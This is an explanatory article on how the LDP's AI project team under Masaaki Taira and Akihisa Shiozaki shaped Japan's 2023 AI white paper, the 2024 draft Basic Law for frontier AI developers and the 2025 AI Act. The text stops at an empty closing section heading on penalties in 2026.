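# Masaaki Taira and Akihisa Shiozaki at the head of the LDP's AI project team

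## Who are Taira and Shiozaki, and how did they divide the work of the AI project team?

Masaaki Taira and Akihisa Shiozaki are members of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament, and belong to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the country's main ruling party. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's public release, the LDP set up a Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, with Taira as chair and Shiozaki as secretary-general. That spring the team produced the party's first AI white paper, which made non-binding recommendations to the government. A working draft of a Basic Law on AI followed in February 2024, and Japan enacted an AI Act in 2025.

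### Two careers

Taira, born in Tokyo in 1967, came to politics from a family business. According to the Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki*, his official profile as a minister, he earned a law degree from Waseda University in 1989, became president of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler at Tokyo's Ota market in 1996 and of the city's Junior Chamber, an association of young business people, in 2003, and entered the House in 2005. He held junior government posts from 2012, and in 2019 and 2020 his duties at the Cabinet Office included IT policy. In an interview with a student newspaper, Gakusei Shinbun's *Masaaki Taira, Member of the House of Representatives* (2025), Taira recalled thinking before he ran that too many politicians were former bureaucrats or had inherited their seats, and that they lacked business sense.

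Shiozaki is an heir of that kind. Born in Matsuyama in 1976, he won the first district of Ehime prefecture in 2021, when his father, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, retired from the seat. By then he had had a long career as a lawyer whom companies hired when they were in trouble. WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a speaker's profile for a Tokyo technology conference in July 2023, lists among his cases the investigation into manipulation of the LIBOR and TIBOR interest rates, a global recall by a Japanese maker of car parts, and his work as counsel to the former Olympus chief executive who exposed the company's accounting scandal. He has degrees from the University of Tokyo, Stanford and the Wharton business school, and he was a policy adviser in the Prime Minister's office in 2006 and 2007. When the AI team started, he had been in parliament for little more than a year, compared with seventeen years for Taira.

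Taira could model the AI team on one he had already led. In January 2022 he became chair of an LDP project team on NFTs (tokens that record ownership of a digital item on a blockchain), and nine weeks later he released its white paper. TEAMZ, an organiser of web3 events, wrote in a speaker's biography that people regard the paper as groundbreaking and "prepared without bureaucratic intervention", though such biographies are promotional. Taira then chaired a project team on web3 (a catch-all term for internet services that run on blockchains), and by mid-2023 Shiozaki was secretary-general of both that team and the AI team.

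Taira told Gakusei Shinbun that the party set up the AI team in January 2023, while the trade newspaper DIGITIMES put the start in February. In its second white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), the team wrote that it had recognised the overwhelming impact of generative AI from late autumn 2022, before either date, and called its first white paper the Big Bang of Japanese AI.

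### How an LDP project team makes policy

A project team is a small working body inside the party. It can hear from people, write a document and send it up through the party to the prime minister, but it cannot instruct a ministry. The AI team sat under the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society, which Takuya Hirai headed in 2023. The headquarters sits under the Policy Research Council, which settles the LDP's policy positions.

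The work starts with hearings. The fullest list covers a later round of 26 meetings, held between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. It appears in the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), which the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee issued under Taira's chairmanship. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the second meeting. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke in March about artificial general intelligence. At other meetings, NTT discussed its Japanese language model, Palantir's Japanese arm discussed defence, and associations raised concerns about AI's effects on voice actors and other creators. Eighteen of the 26 meetings took place in roughly the eight weeks before the end of April.

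The party then relies on a working group of outside lawyers and academics for the draft. The lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe (2023) reported in *AI White Paper*, a notice on his law firm's website, that the March 2023 draft included recommendations from his working group. The party listed seven such advisers for the 2026 paper. Four were practising lawyers, and one, Hisashi Asanuma, had been the top official of the Digital Agency, the ministry for government IT.

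The draft next needs approval from the headquarters and the Policy Research Council before it can be called the party's position. In May 2023 the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI/web3PT proposes to Prime Minister Kishida to formulate a national strategy* (2023), a news notice, reported the outcome for both of Taira's teams, and Taira announced online that the Council had approved the two white papers and that they were "now LDP policies". This stage can go very fast. In December 2025 the subcommittee discussed a draft on strengthening the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates AI systems, and two days later issued the text jointly with the headquarters as the Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an "urgent proposal".

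The teams deliver their white papers at a small ceremony with a photograph. The AI and web3 teams presented theirs to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023, and later papers have also gone to the responsible minister.

Taira described the yearly policy calendar in a talk to investors and executives in Tokyo on 26 April 2026, according to the press release *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (PR Times, 2026). He said February and March are the time to plant ideas. The party's teams finish their papers in late April, before the Golden Week holidays, and the LDP folds them into its growth strategy around the end of May. The government publishes its own strategy two or three weeks later, and by then anyone can read it. He advised investors to watch the party's papers in April and May.

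The dates of the AI papers fit this calendar well. The first white paper was in draft on 30 March 2023 and reached Kishida on 9 May. For the 2026 paper, the subcommittee heard its last presenters on 22 April, met the next day to compile the text, and issued it in May.

In the same talk Taira made his best-known remark about his own influence: "When I create a PT, it almost becomes national policy." (PT is the usual abbreviation for project team.) As examples he listed web3 in 2022, generative AI in 2023, cybersecurity and fusion energy in 2024, and AI and on-chain finance in 2026. He also traced the founding of AISI to a proposal by an LDP team. The event's host issued the press release, which is promotional throughout. But the remark has some basis, since a project team paper that the party approves in May has a fair chance of appearing in a government document in June.

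The expansion of AISI is one example of the government adopting a subcommittee proposal. The subcommittee had asked the government to use Britain's institute as its benchmark and to increase AISI's staff from 30 to 60 as a first step. The Cabinet Office's response to the subcommittee's proposals, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, lists this request beside Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's instruction to aim for 200, on a par with Britain. The document does not establish whether the subcommittee persuaded Takaichi or she persuaded it.

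That uncertainty applies to the whole procedure. DIGITIMES, citing the Japanese industrial daily Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun, reported in April 2023 that the AI team had moved the lead on AI strategy from Kasumigaseki, the ministries' quarter of Tokyo, to Nagatacho, where the politicians work. The claim has some merit, because ministries used to propose policy and politicians used to review it. (The article does contain an error, calling the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio a professor at the University of Tokyo.) But officials stayed involved, at least in the later round, when ministries or government agencies presented at 15 of the 26 meetings behind the 2026 paper. When the government adopts a party paper's recommendation, the idea may well have started with an official.

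### Chair and secretary-general

By custom, the chair of an LDP team presides over its meetings, settles disputes about the text and answers for the result to the party leadership and the press. The secretary-general, *jimukyokucho* in Japanese, runs the daily work by setting the agenda, finding speakers, dealing with officials and advisers, and preparing a draft. Shiozaki's title is translated as "Secretary General" in one place and "executive director" in another. His post is separate from that of the secretary-general of the whole party, who is one of its most powerful figures.

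Under that division of labour, Taira would have supplied the authority and Shiozaki most of the hours. This is plausible for a senior member with several teams to look after and a new member with a litigator's habits, but it is hard to check because the party keeps its policy meetings closed. In the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*, advisers whom the party calls "reverse mentors" reviewed the running of the Digital Society headquarters. They liked the access to experts and the fact that members debated without regard to seniority, which is relevant for a first-term member such as Shiozaki. They complained that the party does not disclose who spoke or what they said, and that it publishes hardly any of the materials. The party says confidentiality makes for livelier debate.

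The record of Taira's role in 2023 consists of the chairmanship, the announcement of the Council's approval and his later recollections. He told Gakusei Shinbun that through the team "we were able to identify" what Japan lacked: graphics processors for generative AI, a domestic language model strong in Japanese, datasets to counter the biases of foreign systems, places to learn, and data centres. He did not tell the paper who had done which part.

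Shiozaki is most visible as the person who explained the team's work. CNET Japan's *We won’t build the Battleship Yamato anymore* covered a Tokyo conference in the summer of 2023 where he explained the party's AI proposals and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to agree on rules for generative AI. On 25 July he spoke at WebX for twenty minutes with an executive from the software company Salesforce about how nations can keep up with new technology. The chair normally speaks for a team, so he and Taira evidently shared that job.

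Sanbe's notice shows that outside advisers supplied part of the text of the 2023 white paper. *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a biography from the McCain Institute, an American policy institute, calls him the paper's "lead author", but it dates from at least two years later. The only evidence of who invited speakers and dealt with the ministries is the two men's titles. A secretary-general would normally have done both.

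### Offices since 2023

Taira and Shiozaki's joint leadership of the AI team is confirmed for a shorter period than later descriptions suggest. Shiozaki was still secretary-general in July 2023. He also served as Parliamentary Vice-Minister of Health, Labour and Welfare, a junior government post. The McCain Institute lists this among his former offices without dates, but his WebX profile of July 2023 does not include it, so his term probably began later. Members usually put party policy posts aside when they enter government, so Shiozaki may have handed the secretary-generalship to a colleague, but neither biography mentions a handover or a successor. This uncertainty matters for the Basic Law proposal of February 2024, which may fall within his time at the ministry.

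Taira's dates are firmer. TEAMZ still listed him as chair of the AI team in about 2024, alongside a new team on fusion energy. On 1 October 2024 he joined Shigeru Ishiba's cabinet as Minister for Digital Transformation, with duties that included cybersecurity and administrative reform. He left on 21 October 2025, after 386 days by the count in a summary of his farewell press conference, the Digital Agency's *平大臣退任記者会見(令和7年10月21日)* (2025). The agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025* (2025) records the party headquarters handing him its digital policy paper on 20 May 2025, a procedure he had earlier used from the party's side.

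It is less clear who led the party's AI work in his absence. The agency's notice credits the proposal to the headquarters as a whole and names nobody from the party. By March 2025, the crypto news site Coinlive had reported that Shiozaki was leading a new Web3 Working Group, with experts from the old project team as consultants. Coinlive did not report that he had also taken over the AI work, though that would be a natural inference.

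Taira returned to party work almost immediately. Under Takaichi, who succeeded Ishiba, he became head of the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, acting head of the Digital Society headquarters and chair of the AI and web3 Subcommittee, according to the crypto exchange bitbank's *平将明議員、高市内閣下で引き続きAI・Web3の担当者に*. In the 2026 team on AI and on-chain finance, he is deputy chair under Seiji Kihara, and Hideki Murai is secretary-general, according to the Liberal Democratic Party's *Policy Recommendations from Project Team on Next-Generation AI and On-Chain Finance Vision*, a notice on Taira's website. Taira's secondary role there slightly weakens the boast about creating teams. The party submitted its next general digital paper to Hisashi Matsumoto, Taira's successor as minister, on 21 May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on “Digital Nippon 2026”* (2026).

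| Date | Taira | Shiozaki |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2023 | Chair of the AI and web3 project teams | Secretary-general of both teams (confirmed for July 2023) |
| Probably after July 2023; dates not established | | Parliamentary Vice-Minister of Health, Labour and Welfare |
| 2024, until October | Chair of the AI and fusion energy teams; from January, chair of the House special committee on nuclear power issues | Team post not confirmed |
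| 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025 | Minister for Digital Transformation | Leader of the party's Web3 Working Group (by March 2025) |
| Late 2025 to 2026 | Head of the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters; acting head of the Digital Society headquarters; chair of the AI and web3 Subcommittee | An LDP vice-chairman for parliamentary affairs (2025 or later) |
| Spring 2026 | Deputy chair of the AI and on-chain finance team | |

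Shiozaki's last post in the table concerns the handling of business in the Diet and has no special link to AI, but he has remained known for AI policy since his AI title ended. In January 2026, when Taira led the party's AI subcommittee, the MLex reporter Jeyup S Kwaak (2026) described Shiozaki as an "architect" of the LDP's AI policy in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*.

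## What did the 2023 white paper propose, and how much of it was Shiozaki's work?

The team produced its first white paper in about eight weeks. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), a draft of 30 March, dates the team's founding to 3 February, so DIGITIMES had the right month and Taira, who later recalled January, was wrong by a few days at least. The team held its first hearing on the day it was founded and its seventh and last on 23 March.

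Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency spoke at the first hearing, as did Sanbe, one of the team's advisers. The team later heard from Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, and the British image-generator maker Stability AI. Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the team that AI would probably affect almost all white-collar work. Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony's computer science laboratory, compared the moment to the invention of the engine, the semiconductor and the internet.

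The draft's cover is marked "strictly confidential", but Sanbe's law firm announced its publication the same day and linked to the full text. The final version followed two weeks later. The file name of a Japanese summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), includes the date 13 April and a note that the word "draft" had been removed. The team met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April, between the two versions, but his visit seems to have changed little, since the English summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023), repeats the March draft's thirty recommendations almost unchanged. Kishida received the paper on 9 May.

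### The five parts

The team argued in the first part that Japan was behind and had no adequate plan to catch up. Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in a Swiss institute's table of digital competitiveness, and came last on items such as the use of data. Its researchers accounted for 1.5% of the authors at a leading computer vision conference, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States. The government had published an AI strategy every year from 2019 to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter in its general innovation strategy. The team asked for a new national strategy and a "command post" to run AI policy, with more staff and help from outside experts.

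The second part covers the models, data and computing power Japan would need to develop AI itself. Most of the experts the team consulted thought that Japan could not soon build a competitive foundation model (a large model, such as GPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks) on its own. The team therefore advised companies and researchers to build on foreign models first and learn from them, while the state kept paying for basic research at home. Shiozaki's remark that summer about not building another Yamato, the giant battleship Japan lost in 1945, fits this advice.

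On data, the team wanted the government to archive public records in a form that AI developers could use, and to lead the creation of a Japanese-language corpus. It also wanted Japan to supply good Japanese data to foreign developers. It gave the example of an image generator that drew Japanese scenes badly because it had been trained on too few of them. On computing, the team cited research that found models improve dramatically once their training takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations. Few Japanese institutions could afford training on that scale, so the team proposed a shared national facility modelled on the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a public supercomputer for AI research.

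The third part, on government, has the most practical proposals. The team wanted ministries to start several pilot projects at once, and suggested using AI to draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, write minutes, check application forms for omissions and answer the public's questions about regulations. A central support team would collect examples and help other offices copy them. For cities, the team proposed looser rules for special economic zones. One scheme required a city to offer advanced services in about five fields, and the team thought one or two would be enough if AI made a large difference in them.

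The part on business is less substantial. The team recommended an urgent study of how foundation models would affect each industry, faster migration to cloud computing for small firms, retraining for workers, and a chief digital officer at every company above a certain size. Most of these recommendations are for the government to encourage or support something, and none has a budget or a deadline.

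In the fifth part, on regulation, the team proposed adding AI literacy to the school curriculum and promptly issuing guidance on whether pupils could use language models. It also asked the government to consider guidelines on generative AI and intellectual property, to curb abuse without slowing the technology.

### The argument for some binding rules

Japan had relied on soft law since 2019, when the government adopted principles for "human-centric" AI. Guidelines followed, and existing laws dealt with AI in particular fields such as medicine and transport. According to the LDP's draft, nobody in government was considering binding law for AI in general. The team thought this position was becoming hard to maintain.

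It began with the harms, which it sorted into three groups:

- **Human rights, health and safety.** Criminals could use AI, companies could exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people, and a state could use it to watch its citizens as authoritarian governments do.
- **National security.** The team listed military uses, cyberattacks, disinformation, the loss of data and technology to other countries, and foreign AI products that spy on their users.
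- **Democracy.** Foreign powers could interfere in elections or spread falsehoods about history to inflame opinion. Deepfakes could impersonate politicians, and someone could bury a bill under a mass of machine-written comments.

The team then compared Japan with other countries. The EU had been working since about 2019 on a law that sorted AI uses into four levels of risk, with stricter rules for the higher levels. In the United States, members of both parties had been considering bills on human rights and security. The team wrote that the United States and the EU were cooperating to make their legal systems compatible, and that China already had binding rules in force.

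The white paper concluded from this that the risk of choosing an entirely different framework would in time outweigh the benefit. It gave three reasons: companies would increasingly sell AI products across borders, the leading foundation models came mostly from American and European platforms, and the security risks were growing. If Japan's rules were very different, its AI market could become isolated.

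The team recommended that the government study foreign regulation and examine specifically where Japan needed countermeasures, "including legal regulation", against serious human rights violations, threats to security and interference in democracy. This left open whether Japan should pass a law. The team also warned that binding laws alone could not keep up with AI, and wanted guidelines and standards that the government could revise quickly. In the same chapter, it asked the government to reduce regulation elsewhere by using regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials exempt from some rules) faster and removing old requirements for paper documents or in-person inspections.

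The weak point was the comparison with America. A year later, in the LDP's 2024 white paper, the team itself described the EU as relying on comprehensive legislation and the United States as relying on voluntary commitments by large developers, backed by existing laws. By February 2025, according to *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Japan, the United States and the EU were all slowing down on regulation. The fear of isolation was reasonable in March 2023, but it was based on the expectation, which proved wrong, that Japan's partners would keep moving towards strict common rules.

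### The "lead author" credit

The McCain Institute, whose later biography calls Shiozaki the "lead author" of this paper, gives no details of what he wrote.

The 2023 documents divide the credit differently. In the March draft, the party attributes the text to the team and names Taira as chair, but does not mention Shiozaki. It also thanks the working group for a great deal of help with organising the issues and writing. Four of the group's five members were lawyers: Sanbe, Jun Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu Koyano, who ran its secretariat. The fifth, Takuya Kudo, came from the consulting firm McKinsey. In its notice, Sanbe's firm lists him under "Authors" and names the project team as publisher.

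WebX's long profile of Shiozaki from July 2023, three months after publication, lists his legal cases, a lawyer-of-the-year award and his election as class president at Wharton. It would have been a natural place to claim authorship of the white paper, but on AI it gives only his post as secretary-general. When Shiozaki explained the proposals at the Tokyo conference that summer, CNET Japan described them as the party's. Taira used "we" in his later account of the team's findings. In these accounts, neither man separated his own work from the team's or the advisers'.

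Shiozaki probably still did more on the text than any other politician. A secretary-general normally prepares the draft, and he was a lawyer working with a group made up mostly of lawyers. He can plausibly be called the "lead author" if that means the member who organised the drafting, combined the advisers' contributions and decided what stayed in. The draft's acknowledgement is evidence against his having personally written most of the paper, particularly the chapter on regulation, where the advisers had the most expertise. Kwaak's later word, "architect", fits the organising role better, and it refers to the party's AI policy in general.

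### What the government took up

The Liberal Democratic Party soon claimed that the 2023 white paper had large effects. In December 2023, the party's Digital Society headquarters wrote in an emergency proposal on AI safety, *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言*, that the white paper "and other things" had prompted faster work in government. It listed the AI Strategy Council, the AI Strategy Team and the Hiroshima AI Process among the results. Four months later, in the 2024 white paper, the project team dropped the qualification "and other things". It called the 2023 paper the beginning of everything and wrote that the government had carried out most of its proposals.

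The command post is the party's best example. The government created two bodies. The AI Strategy Team was a group of officials from several ministries under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Kishida. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government Establishes 'AI Strategy Team' to Respond to ChatGPT Spread*, citing the Yomiuri Shimbun, reported that the team would first meet on 24 April. The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, met at Kishida's office on 11 May.

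The handover of the white paper on 9 May cannot have caused either. The officials' team was already at work, and nobody could have assembled eight experts, several ministers and the prime minister in two days. But the draft had been public since the end of March, and Cabinet Office officials had attended the LDP team's hearings since February, so the paper could well have influenced the decision before the handover. ChatGPT could also have influenced it, because it was forcing every ministry to think about the same questions.

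The council's membership is better evidence of a connection. Three of its eight members had worked with the LDP team: Kitano, Okada and Matsuo, who became the council's chair. In the minutes of the first meeting (AI Strategy Council, 2023), one member said that a simple choice for or against hard law was unproductive, and supported reasonable regulation of serious human rights violations, security risks and interference in democracy. These are the white paper's three groups. The minutes do not name speakers, but the comments seem to follow the order of the membership list, which would make this member Okada. Another member preferred to rely on soft law as far as possible.

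Okada stayed on the council, and by December 2024 Tonomura had joined the government's study group on AI legislation, according to the joint minutes of the AI Strategy Council (2024). The advisers could therefore carry the white paper's ideas into government without relying on the politicians.

The new national strategy had a slower start. Kishida told the AI Strategy Council's first meeting that he wanted its work to feed into the general innovation strategy and the government's annual economic policy. The council's provisional paper of 26 May, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), set out its members' own views on international rules, risks and the use of AI. Support for Japanese generative AI then appeared in the draft innovation strategy, where the government had always planned to cover AI, as Digital Watch reported in *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*. A national AI plan and a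 body led by the prime minister, with every minister as a member, came only with the 2025 Act, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*.

The party's claim is weaker on computing power. At the council's first meeting, the industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, submitted a statement that his ministry would use money from the previous fiscal year's supplementary budget to expand ABCI and support private companies. That fiscal year ended on 31 March, the day after the draft. The white paper may have helped the ministry argue for more money, but the first expansion was already funded. The education minister reported at the same meeting that her ministry was consulting experts on guidance for schools, so work on that recommendation had also begun by the time Kishida received the paper.

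The Hiroshima AI Process is harder to trace to the white paper, which asked Japan to take an active part in writing international rules, including at the G7 summit it was due to host, but did not propose a new process. At the end of April the G7's digital ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI, and in May the leaders included the Hiroshima AI Process in their summit statement. The leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October, and the G7 agreed a comprehensive policy framework in December. Japan would have had the opportunity to raise AI as G7 president even without the white paper, but the paper gave Kishida's party a reason to do so.

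The McCain Institute credits Shiozaki with a "central role" in that process too, again without details. According to the team's list of meetings, officials briefed it on the summit's results on 25 May, on the process and its next steps on 18 July, and on further progress on 8 November. Governments conducted the talks, and in July Shiozaki held a post in the party rather than in government. He may have advised Kishida's office or the ministries privately, but his clearest recorded involvement was explaining the process to audiences in Japan.

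One of the pilot projects, using AI to draft ministers' answers, took three years to reach the Diet. When the team proposed it in April 2023, members were still debating whether AI should do this at all, according to The Japan News' *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023). The Digital Agency later built Gennai, a generative AI system for officials. According to the agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026), Takaichi ordered in December 2025 that more than 100,000 officials be given access from May 2026. On 27 May 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told the upper house, in Digital Today's translation, "This answer was also drafted by Gennai." The white paper proposed this early, but by 2026 better models and a shortage of workers gave the government enough reasons of its own to do it.

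## Who drafted the Basic Law proposal, and what became of it?

Five outside advisers to the AI project team (four lawyers and a law professor) wrote the Basic Law proposal of February 2024. The Diet left out nearly all of its binding parts when it passed the AI Act in 2025. In November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would include several of them.

### From the emergency proposal to a draft law

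The 2023 white paper had asked the government to study binding rules for the most serious harms. On 14 December 2023 the party's Digital Society headquarters went further in an emergency proposal on AI safety, asking the government to work towards legislation that would make AI companies follow the voluntary guidelines it was then preparing. The headquarters also asked for full-time staff for the government's AI strategy teams, whose members all had other jobs, and for a safety institute with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI.

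Six weeks later, the Cabinet Office briefed the project team on its plans for the institute, AISI, which existed by February. In the 2024 white paper, the team took credit for the emergency proposal, which the headquarters had issued, and wrote that the government had founded AISI in line with it. Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes in November 2023, which gave the government another reason to hurry.

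The legislation began inside the party. On 31 January 2024 Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, spoke to the team about European and American information law. On 16 February he returned with four lawyers to present a draft, Tonomura, Okada and colleagues' *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). Its nineteen slides outline a law but contain no articles.

The group worried most that Japan would lack information in an emergency. They imagined a large American developer whose model causes trouble in several countries at once. The company would deal first with the American and European authorities, which could compel it to answer, while Japan waited for whatever it chose to share. They also imagined a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process selling a powerful service in Japan while the government knew nothing about the model's training data or security.

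Like the team in 2023, the group argued that other major powers were moving towards binding rules, but its American evidence was again weak. The group acknowledged that President Biden's executive order bound only federal agencies, and the rule it cited on reporting by cloud providers was still a proposal.

### How the scheme would have worked

The law would have applied to frontier AI models, which the slides also call "specific AI foundation models". The state would have designated developers according to their models' "scale" and "purpose". The group did not set a threshold, but the possible measures they suggested were the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and whether a model was for general use. According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, the group did not intend to include small models or start-ups.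 Unlike the EU, they did not propose to ban any service because of its content.

A designated developer would have seven duties:

1. Test its models for safety in especially risky areas, using both its own staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
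4. Help third parties to find and report vulnerabilities.
5. Tell users when they are dealing with generative AI.
6. Publish what its models can and cannot do.
7. Support research on AI's risks to society.

The group took these from eight voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies had made to the American government. It dropped only the eighth, a promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest problems. Japan would have turned promises the largest developers had already made into legal duties, which made the list hard for those companies to oppose.

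The law would state the duties only in general terms, and companies or their industry associations would write the detailed standards and codes of conduct. Lawyers call this co-regulation. The group cited as models the technical standards that support the EU's AI law and Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms. Such rules can change faster than a statute, but companies gain a large say in how strict they are. The group left open whether other interested parties should help write the codes and whether private bodies should certify developers.

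Suppose an American company offers a general-purpose model through a chatbot with millions of Japanese users. The group had not decided whether the government would designate the company on its own initiative, which would require the power to investigate the model first, or require the company to come forward. Once designated, the company would have to test for risks, such as the model helping users carry out cyberattacks. The law would not set the number of testers or the frequency of tests, but an industry code might, for example by requiring outside testing before each major release.

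The company would then report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI. Officials would review the reports, could hear from outside parties, and would publish their findings. They could also ask the company to correct problems. If criminals used the model to attack Japanese hospitals, officials could demand a special report and inspect the company's premises.

A company that refused to report or disobeyed an order would face a financial surcharge or criminal penalties, and a private certifier could suspend its certificate. It is less clear whether a company that cooperated but had tested badly would be penalized, because the enforcement slide lists penalties for breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, while the one-page summary at the end lists them for breaches of "duties" in general. The group had not settled the size of the penalties or how far the law would apply abroad,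 which matters a great deal for inspections when a company's engineers and computers are in California.

### The five authors

The authorship is well documented. On their first slide the five described themselves as volunteers from the project team's working group, and the party's list of meetings gives the same names for 16 February:

- Keiji Tonomura, a lawyer at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu
- Atsushi Okada, a lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto
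- Naoto Ikegai, the Hitotsubashi professor
- Hayato Maruta, a lawyer
- Masaharu Koyano, a lawyer

The slides give the names only in Japanese characters. The party's 2026 English white paper confirms the readings for Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who were all in that year's working group. Okada is the adviser from 2023 whose first name also appears as Jun, another reading of the same character.

The party's 2024 and 2026 white papers both attribute the draft to members of the working group. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute called it a private proposal submitted to the project team. Calling the drafters "volunteers" probably mattered to the party, because it let the team test reactions to a binding law without committing to one.

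Neither Taira nor Shiozaki appears on the slides. Taira can fairly be called the draft's sponsor, since he led the team that received it, his website hosts a copy, and two months later the team recommended its approach to the government. There is no comparable record for Shiozaki, whose post in the team in early 2024 is unconfirmed. He had worked with Tonomura, Okada and Koyano on the 2023 paper and could have encouraged the group or commented on the text, but no available document shows that he did. Atsumi & Sakai's newsletter links to a copy of the draft on a blog in the name of Masanao Ozaki, another LDP member of the House. This may mean that a different member was handling the team's papers by then, although a blog post is weak evidence.

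### What the 2024 white paper kept

The team published its second white paper on 11 April 2024. In it, the team made voluntary guidelines the basis of Japanese AI policy and asked the government to create "the minimum necessary" legal framework for models with extremely large risks, taking account of the volunteers' ideas. The team wrote that some legal duties on safety and transparency were needed for developing AI that could threaten the public's security.

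The team therefore kept the draft's target and its central principle, that the developers of the most dangerous models should have binding duties. It attached an outline of the draft as an annex, but its recommendations left out the seven duties, the inspections and the penalties. It asked the government to work out the law's scope and content in light of developments abroad, which left officials free to do much less than the draft proposed.

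On the day the white paper came out, BSA (2024), a trade association for large software companies, told the party that it supported the draft's purpose and welcomed the private sector's role in co-regulation. This is only mild evidence that opposition from companies did not stop the draft at this stage, because a lobby group can support a law's purpose and still oppose its details later.

### From the draft to the AI Act

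The government took up the question the following month. *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), by the officials' AI Strategy Team, has a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI and discusses when to apply hard law. A study group under the AI Strategy Council then held seven meetings from July 2024. Ikegai and Tonomura were on the study group, and Okada was still on the council. 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that all three attended the joint meeting on 4 February 2025, the date of the final interim report.

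Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) reported that by December the experts had concluded that the law should regulate only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. They did want a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information after a serious problem. The cabinet, which by then included Taira, approved a bill on 28 February 2025, and the Diet passed it on 28 May.

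One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from a network of law firms, describes the AI Act as a basic law, meaning one that mostly gives tasks to the state. Of its 28 articles, only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies, which must try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government policy.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. It requires the state to collect information about AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and follow up with guidance, advice or "other necessary measures". However, a company that ignores the state's questions faces no fine. Press reports suggested that the government might publicly name companies in some cases.

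| | Basic Law proposal, 2024 | AI Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of powerful foundation models, once the state designates them | Any company that develops, sells or uses AI in its business |
| Duties | Seven specific duties, including safety tests | Try to use AI; cooperate with government policy |
| Detailed standards | Codes written by companies or industry associations | Non-binding state guidelines in line with international norms |
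| Reporting | Regular reports to the state or a body such as AISI | No regular reports; the state can ask for information |
| State powers | Publish reviews, seek corrections, demand reports, inspect premises | Investigate; give guidance, advice and information |
| Penalties | Surcharges and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |

The Act covers far more companies than the draft would have, but imposes almost no obligations on them. The responsible minister told the Diet in April 2025 that it also covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan.

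### Was the draft the foundation of the Act?

The party wrote in its 2026 white paper that the volunteers' draft "became the foundation of the AI Act". The CSIS analysis of February 2025 describes almost the opposite, a shift from planned regulation to a light-touch approach.

The party can point to the fact that three of the draft's five authors had seats on the bodies that prepared the Act. The content also partly carried over. The first part of the draft was about promoting AI through research funding, training and a stronger AISI, and promotion became the Act's main focus. Article 16 also weakly addresses the group's fear that Japan would lack information in a crisis. But promoting AI was already government policy before February 2024. The new part of the draft was the regime for frontier developers, and none of that regime's provisions reached the Act. The party was also judging its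 own work, and the same three authors were among its advisers.

CSIS describes the content better. In April 2024 the ruling party formally asked for binding duties on the riskiest models, and a year later its government passed a law without any. "Planned regulation" is a little strong, though, because the government had never adopted the draft.

The Japanese experts said they chose their approach because excessive regulation might hold back innovation. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 could also have influenced them, but the United States did not revoke Biden's order until January 2025, after they had made their choice.

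The Diet postponed the binding parts of the draft rather than rejecting them for good. In their summary of the interim report, the council and study group advised the government to keep examining the legal system for future risks. The Act has a review clause, and a resolution by the lower house's Cabinet Committee called on the government to consider regulation in proportion to risk if new dangers appeared that existing rules could not handle.

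### The return of penalties in 2026

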